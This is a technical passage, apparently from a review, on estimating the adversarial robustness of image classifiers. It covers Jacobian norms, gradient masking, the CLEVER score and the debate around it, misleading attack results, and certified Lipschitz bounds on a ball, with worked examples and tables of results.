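Within a single method, the constant tracked robustness better. Raising $\beta$ in TRADES from 1 to 6 more than halved the constant and raised accuracy under attack by 5 points. With $\beta = 6$, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the constant further, to 8.13, and raised accuracy under attack to 52.32 percent. With adversarial training, dropout raised the constant from 26.23 to 31.59, and accuracy under attack fell slightly.

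Even within one method, lowering the constant improves robustness only up to a point. In a small MNIST network, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered the constant from 7.83 to 2.87, but the network was moving towards giving the same output for every image. Its accuracy fell from 98.96 to 97.54 percent on unaltered images and from 96.66 to 93.68 percent under attack.

Robust accuracy has risen a great deal since 2020. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison keeps about 75 percent accuracy under stronger attacks at the same distance, compared with 48.58 percent for the best network in the table. It is also almost as accurate on unaltered images as the table's ordinary network. This supports the argument from separation that high accuracy and robustness are compatible, although robust accuracy is still far from the 100 percent that the theorem allows.

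## Estimates for the region around a test point, and gradient masking

A network can have a tiny Jacobian norm at an input and still change its prediction very close by. Take a classifier with one input that chooses between two labels by the sign of

$$f(x) = \tanh(50(x - 0.1)).$$

At $x = 0$ the output is −0.9999 and the derivative is about 0.009. The label changes at $x = 0.1$, where the derivative is 50, roughly 5,500 times its value at $x = 0$. Linear extrapolation from $x = 0$ would put the change at a distance of about 110.

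### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they are small or uninformative at the data points even though a nearby input changes the prediction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines masking by whether the gradients help an attack find adversarial examples. A defence that relies on masking defeats some attacks, but the adversarial examples still exist. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it without designing a new attack for each network suspected of masking.

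Saturation is one cause, because a tanh or sigmoid unit is nearly flat when its input is far from zero. A network can therefore be flat at a picture and steep a short distance away. The Jacobian norm of the function above is misleadingly small at 0, but some attacks still succeed. The derivative there is small but positive, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient steps to the right and crosses the boundary. If the factor 50 becomes 500, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\tanh(-50)$ to −1 and the derivative to exactly zero, which leaves this attack with no direction to follow.

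Saturation at the output affects the attack but not the Jacobian of the logits. In the two-label cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + e^{-M})$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1 + e^{-M}$ to 1 once the margin $M$ exceeds about 17. The computed loss is then zero and its gradient is useless to the attack, though the Jacobian can still be large.

Sharp bends in the function can mislead both the norm and the attack. Suppose the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other label is

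$$g(x) = 1 + x - 20\max(0,\, x - 0.02).$$

At $x = 0$ the slope is 1, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at a distance of 1. An attack that may move by up to 0.1 steps left to lower $g$ and stops at $x = -0.1$, where $g = 0.9$. But $g$ turns downwards at $x = 0.02$ and reaches zero at $x = 0.074$. PGD finds this point only if its random start lies to the right of the bend, which happens in 40 percent of runs.

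Training can produce such bends. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* cites a result that one-step adversarial training can reach its lowest loss with a network whose loss a linear function approximates poorly. The one-step attack then produces harmless perturbations, so the training loss falls without any gain in robustness.

### The CLEVER score

One remedy is to measure the gradient at many points around the input. CLEVER, a score that Weng and others proposed in 2018, uses these measurements to estimate the robust radius. Let $c$ be the predicted label for an input $x$, and let $j$ be another label.

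1. Choose a radius $R$ and draw many random points from the ball of that radius around $x$, divided into batches.
2. At each point, compute the norm of the gradient of $f_c - f_j$, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the largest gradient norm in the ball.
5. Divide the logit difference at $x$ by this number, and return the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

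The third step rests on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If a quantity cannot exceed some finite value $a$, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows, under fairly general conditions, the distribution

$$G(y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad\text{for } y < a,$$

where $b$ and $c$ here describe its width and shape. Fitting the distribution gives an estimate of $a$, which can be higher than any gradient norm in the sample. The last step is the local margin certificate with this estimate in place of a proven constant.

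For the tanh function at $x = 0$, the margin is 0.9999. With $R = 0.05$, the largest derivative in the interval is 1.33. The ratio of the margin to this derivative is 0.75, so the score is capped at $R$, which is 0.05. With $R = 0.2$, the interval contains the steep part, so the largest derivative is 50 and the score is 0.02. Both scores are below the true distance of 0.1, as they should be. Random sampling easily finds the steep part here, since the derivative is within 10 percent of its maximum on about 3 percent of the larger interval.

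### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

A security guarantee needs a lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound. CLEVER was meant to solve this problem, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that it does not, because it only estimates the lower bound and the estimate can exceed the true size. Gradient masking makes attacks overestimate this size, and Goodfellow shows that it makes CLEVER overestimate it too.

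CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), addressing the sources of masking one at a time. They first argue that the score uses logits, so saturation of the final sigmoid or softmax does not affect it. This is correct, and it rules out the problem of the loss rounding to zero, but saturated hidden units can still flatten the logits. For example, a network whose two logits are $\tanh(50(x-0.1))$ and the negative of that has nearly flat logits at $x=0$.

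Their second point is that CLEVER takes gradients at a large number of random points and is therefore likely to leave the region where the gradients are masked. For one input this holds, but it can fail badly in high dimensions. Let $x$ be a CIFAR-10 picture, measured from the test picture, and let the logit difference depend only on its component along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$f(x) = \tanh(50(v \cdot x - 0.1)).$$

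The boundary is still 0.1 away. A random point in the ball of radius 0.2 is displaced from the centre in all 3,072 dimensions, so its component along $v$ is typically only 0.0036. Among half a million random points, the largest component is about 0.018, where the gradient norm is about 0.05. Dividing the margin by 0.05 gives about 20, so CLEVER returns its cap of 0.2, twice the true distance. To return a correct value, the fitted distribution would have to extrapolate from a gradient norm of 0.05 to one of at least 10.

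The developers' third point is about layers without a useful derivative. Some defences round each pixel to one of a few levels before passing it to the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation returns zero. For these networks, the developers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from the literature on attacks that runs the real layer in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass.

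This makes the score finite and informative, but the gradients come from a different function. The rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at each step of the staircase. Goodfellow's main point therefore still holds. CLEVER may be a good estimate for many networks, but a user who needs a guarantee cannot tell from the score whether it is a good estimate for their network.

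Luo and colleagues describe a method that searches for steep points by maximising the gradient norm over the inputs with a standard optimiser, instead of sampling at random. Starting from $x = 0$ in the tanh example, it would move right, because the derivative increases in that direction, and find the derivative of 50. However, the method needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so the norm has zero slope almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

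### Attacks that fail for the wrong reasons

Researchers often attack a network to check whether its low norm reflects robustness. This check is weak if the training that lowers the norm also makes the attack less effective. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that this happens in ordinary networks not designed to hide their gradients. They identified three reasons why gradient-based attacks can fail on networks that are not robust.

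The first cause of gradient masking is a loss close to zero. In a small CIFAR-10 network trained without regularisation, the images that withstood a one-step attack of 8/255 had an average margin of 18.7 and an average loss of 0.0011. The images that the attack changed had an average margin of 7.2 and an average loss of 0.064. An attack computed on a second network, without the first network's gradients, reduced accuracy to 13.2 percent, slightly lower than the 14.0 percent left by the attack that used those gradients. This is a standard symptom of masking, since access to the gradients should make an attack stronger. To avoid the problem, Lee and Chandrakasan compute the loss for the second most likely label, which is large when the ordinary loss is small.

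The second reason is that units switch on and off as the input moves, so the gradient at the original image no longer describes the network at the perturbed one. A one-step attack of 8/255 switched 7.7 percent of the ReLUs in the same network and changed 20.6 percent of the choices in its max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. Using smooth substitutes for both operations in the backward pass remedies this.

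The third reason is that attacks need more steps to succeed against some networks. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer WideResNet with weight decay that grew tenfold every 40 epochs, and attacked it with perturbations of Euclidean norm at most 0.5. After five steps of PGD it kept 7.1 percent accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for the same design without regularisation. After 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1 percent. Starting the attack in a direction where the gradient changes quickly reduced accuracy after five steps to 3.6 or 4.8 percent, depending on the method, with the same number of backward passes.

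They then compared training regimes on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm limit of 4/255. "Improved" means that the attack includes their remedies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | One-step, improved | PGD | PGD, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Growing weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% | 36.46% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
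| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 31.50% | 9.86% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75% | 24.93% | 23.18% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

Spectral normalisation lost more than two thirds of its apparent robustness under both attacks. The input-gradient penalty, which penalises the gradient of the loss rather than the Jacobian of the logits, was almost unaffected. But the result depends on the data and architecture. On TinyImageNet, a 50-layer WideResNet with the same kind of penalty kept 12.9 percent accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255, and 6.7 percent under the improved version. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the improved attack made almost no difference to spectral normalisation.

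These experiments did not measure a Jacobian norm, so they are not direct evidence that the norm is misleading. The zero-loss failures tend to come with large logits, where the norm would also be large and would suggest less robustness than the failed attack does. Strong weight decay is more worrying. In the sweep by Khromov and Singh, stronger decay lowered the largest spectral norm at the training images. Someone who measured that norm and ran five steps of PGD could find a lower norm and higher accuracy under attack, although a longer attack would break the network completely. This scenario combines results from two sets of networks, but nothing in either makes it unlikely.

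Comparisons of network width carry the same risk. Jacobian norms fall with width once a network is large enough to fit its training data, and wide networks often look more robust under attack. In one comparison by Lee and Chandrakasan, widening a small CIFAR-10 network sixteenfold raised accuracy by 10.1 points under PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. When the remedies for zero loss and for switching units were applied, the gain was 0.4 points.

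Better attacks estimate robust accuracy more closely but can still overestimate it. For one MNIST network, exact verification showed that robust accuracy at a maximum-norm distance of 0.4 was 52.4 percent, while ordinary PGD gave 55.0 percent and the improved attack gave 54.1 percent.

### Exact bounds on a ball

Sampling and attacks can both miss the point in the ball where the Jacobian's spectral norm is largest. A proof of an upper bound on the norm has to cover every input in the ball, which for a ReLU network means every on/off pattern of the units that can occur there.

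The mixed-integer program of Jordan and Dimakis searches for the input and the on/off pattern of the ReLUs that give the largest gradient norm. Linear inequalities tie each ReLU's on/off variable to the sign of the unit's input. The backward pass multiplies slopes by these variables. Linear inequalities can express each product exactly because one factor is 0 or 1 and the other has known bounds.

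If the ball is small, many variables are fixed in advance. In the small ReLU network at (1, 0.999) with radius 0.4, the inputs to the first two units stay positive throughout the ball, so both units are always on. The input to the third unit ranges from −0.401 to 0.399, so that unit can be on or off. The solver therefore compares only two cases, with spectral norms of 3.414 and 4.

The number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so the method took about a minute per region even for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units.

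### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

Faster methods let every undecided unit have any slope between 0 and 1 and calculate an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm. The bound is always valid because these slopes cover the whole Clarke Jacobian at every input in the ball, including inputs on the borders between linear pieces. It can be too high because it also includes combinations of slopes that no input produces.

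The function $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$, shows the problem. Its slope is $d_1 + d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. In an interval around 0, each unit can be on or off, so each slope is only known to lie between 0 and 1, and the bound on their sum is 2. The true slope is 1, because exactly one unit is on at any input other than 0.

Splitting the ball can tighten the bound. For $x > 0$ the first unit is on and the second is off, which gives a slope of 1, and for $x < 0$ the first is off and the second is on. The larger of the two results is 1, the exact value. This procedure, called branch and bound, gets closer to the exact answer with every split, but in the worst case it needs as many cases as the integer program.

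Tighter bounds on the hidden values also help, since they leave fewer units undecided. Linear bound propagation encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input $x$ ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is $0.75x + 0.75$, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Expressing these lines as functions of the network's input preserves some of the dependencies between units that plain intervals lose.

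In 2022, Shi and others combined linear bound propagation on the Clarke Jacobian with branch and bound. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, say that the method gives bounds nearly as tight as those from integer programming and can be used on larger networks. It bounds the Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm, so it doesn't bound the spectral norm directly.

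Han and Kim reduce the bound by replacing the undecided ReLUs that contribute most to it with straight lines, whose slope is known everywhere, and then continuing to train the network. Replacing undecided ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 can raise the local Lipschitz constant, although Han and Kim state that it never does. For the function above, replacing both ReLUs with lines of slope 1 gives $x - (-x) = 2x$, which doubles the constant. Such replacements never raise the simple interval bound, which was already 2 for this function.

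### Semidefinite bounds, one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the Euclidean constant on a ball, which is the one that corresponds to the spectral norm. Their method starts from a property of each hidden unit. If the slope of its activation function lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then for any two inputs the change $\Delta\phi$ in its output lies between $\alpha\,\Delta v$ and $\beta\,\Delta v$, where $\Delta v$ is the change in its input. Therefore

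$$(\Delta\phi - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta\phi - \beta\,\Delta v) \le 0 .$$

Now suppose there are a positive number $F$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, one for each unit, such that every possible combination of changes satisfies

$$F\|\Delta y\|_2^2 - \|\Delta x\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\Delta\phi_i - \alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\Delta\phi_i - \beta_i\Delta v_i),$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the changes in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never positive, so $\|\Delta y\|_2 \le \|\Delta x\|_2/\sqrt{F}$, and $1/\sqrt{F}$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the largest such $F$ is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve reliably but slowly. An earlier method, LipSDP, solves one large program for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani split it into a small problem for each layer, so the time grows only in proportion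 to depth.

They use the ball to narrow the slope limits. At each layer, the method already has a bound on how fast each unit's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the radius gives a range for the input, which limits the unit's slope. In the tanh example with radius 0.05, the unit's input is −5 at the centre and changes at a rate of 50, so it ranges from −7.5 to −2.5. The slope of tanh is at most 0.0266 there, which gives a constant of 1.33. With radius 0.2, the range is −15 to 5, which includes 0, where the slope is 1, so the constant becomes 50. Both constants are exact, and the second accounts for the steep part of the function, which the derivative at the centre misses.

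The method has three versions. The most accurate one chooses a separate weight for every unit, a faster one uses a single weight per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a formula. The table shows their bounds for an untrained network with five layers of 128 units, whose Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball is 0.235 and whose layer product is 67.0.

| Radius of the ball | Weight per unit | Weight per layer | Formula |
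|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.21 | 13.80 | 23.03 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.47 | 20.70 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.21 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 11.51 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 10.88 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.29 |

The norm at the centre is a lower bound on the constant, so the first two versions are practically exact at the smallest radius. At radius 1/25 the constant lies between 0.235 and 0.95, and the table doesn't show how much of this gap comes from the method and how much from the network being steeper nearby.

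In deep networks the bound can increase abruptly as the radius grows. For a 60-layer network with a norm of 0.0000063 at the centre, the most accurate version of the bound is 0.000029 at radius 1/25 and almost $10^{12}$ at radius 1/5. Loose ranges in one layer make the ranges in the next layer looser, so the bound is useless beyond a certain radius.

The largest networks tested have 70 layers of 120 units. On a laptop, the most accurate version took 24 minutes and gave a bound of 4,764 for a ball of radius 1. For the same ball, the formula gave 28 million in about three seconds, and the layer product gave $8 \times 10^{14}$. These networks are fully connected and have only five inputs and two outputs. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to later work.

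Working layer by layer also makes the bound less accurate. For one network with five layers of ten units, the most accurate layer-by-layer version gave a bound of 5.93 for the ball, while LipSDP gave 4.94 for the whole input space. The LipSDP bound also holds on the ball, so computing both is worthwhile where LipSDP is practical.

### A standard and a Jacobian-regularised network

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with the Frobenius penalty of Hoffman and colleagues. Both reached 98 percent test accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani computed certified constants for 20 random test points at eight radii, using the version with one weight per layer. They also attacked the whole test set with 40 steps of PGD within the same Euclidean distances. The constants below are averages over the 20 points.

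| Radius | Constant, standard | Constant, penalised | Attack failures, standard | Attack failures, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 4.60% | 2.70% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 1.99% | 1.88% |
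| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

"Attack failures" are pictures that the network gets wrong under attack. The penalised network has smaller constants and fewer failures at every radius, and Xu and Sivaranjani conclude that the constants agree with robustness.

The constants and the failure rates agree only in how they rank the networks. At radius 1/256 the constants differ by a factor of 2.4, but the failure rates differ by 0.08 percentage points, or eight of the 10,000 test pictures. Both rates are close to the 2 percent error expected on unaltered pictures, so the attack probably did not cause most of these failures. At radius 1/2 the penalised network has less than half as many failures, although its constant is only 24 percent smaller.

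The constants at the larger radii also contain almost no local information. At radius 1/2, the standard network has the same constant, 78.7110 to four decimal places, at all 20 points, because the ranges of the hidden units are so wide that the slope limits no longer depend on the image. At radius 1/256, the constants range from 14.6 to 21.1 across points for the standard network and from 5.5 to 9.7 for the penalised one.

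For the penalised network, Xu and Sivaranjani used the constants to compute margin certificates, taking the largest of the eight radii for each point. The average certified radius was 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 that the layer product gives. PGD found errors on only 4.25 percent of the images at a distance of 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius. The true robust radius of a typical image lies between these two distances.

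The certified radius depends on the margin as well as the constant. One of the 20 points has a constant of 7.5 at radius 1/256, close to the average, but a certified radius of only 0.0013. The certificate implies a margin of about 0.014, while the point with the largest certified radius has a margin of about 1.5.

### Confidence at a point and stability around it

A large margin does not guarantee a stable neighbourhood either. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that for any numbers $\tau$, $\varepsilon$ and $C$, there is a classifier and a point with margin greater than $\tau$ and loss less than $\varepsilon$, where the classifier's Lipschitz constant on some ball around the point is greater than $C$.

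Scaling up a classifier's logits can be enough to satisfy the theorem. A linear classifier with logits $k(x+1)$ and 0 has, at $x = 0$, a margin of $k$, a loss below $e^{-k}$ and a Lipschitz constant of $k$. It meets all three conditions when $k$ is large enough, but its label changes at a distance of exactly 1 whatever the value of $k$. A large Lipschitz constant together with a large margin may therefore reflect only the scale of the logits.

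The tanh function gives a stronger example. Let the logits be $10\tanh(50(0.1 - x))$ and 0. At $x = 0$ the margin is 9.999, the loss is 0.00005 and the Jacobian norm is 0.09. All three values make the prediction look safe, but the label changes at $x = 0.1$.

A common way to save computation in adversarial training is to attack only the training pictures that look difficult by their loss, margin, entropy or gradient. Asante and colleagues use the theorem to criticise this approach and instead select pictures by a measure of their neighbourhood. For each picture, they make an altered copy with the same label, for instance by flipping, shifting or partly erasing it, and divide the change in the logits by the change in the input. Attacking only the 20 to 30 percent of pictures with the highest ratios gave robust accuracy comparable to or higher than other methods on four image datasets.

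This ratio never exceeds the Lipschitz constant of a ball that contains both pictures, so a high value proves that the network is steep somewhere between them. But a mirrored or shifted picture is usually much farther from the original than an attack is allowed to go, so the steep region can lie outside the attack's range. A low value proves even less, because the copy tests only one direction out of thousands.
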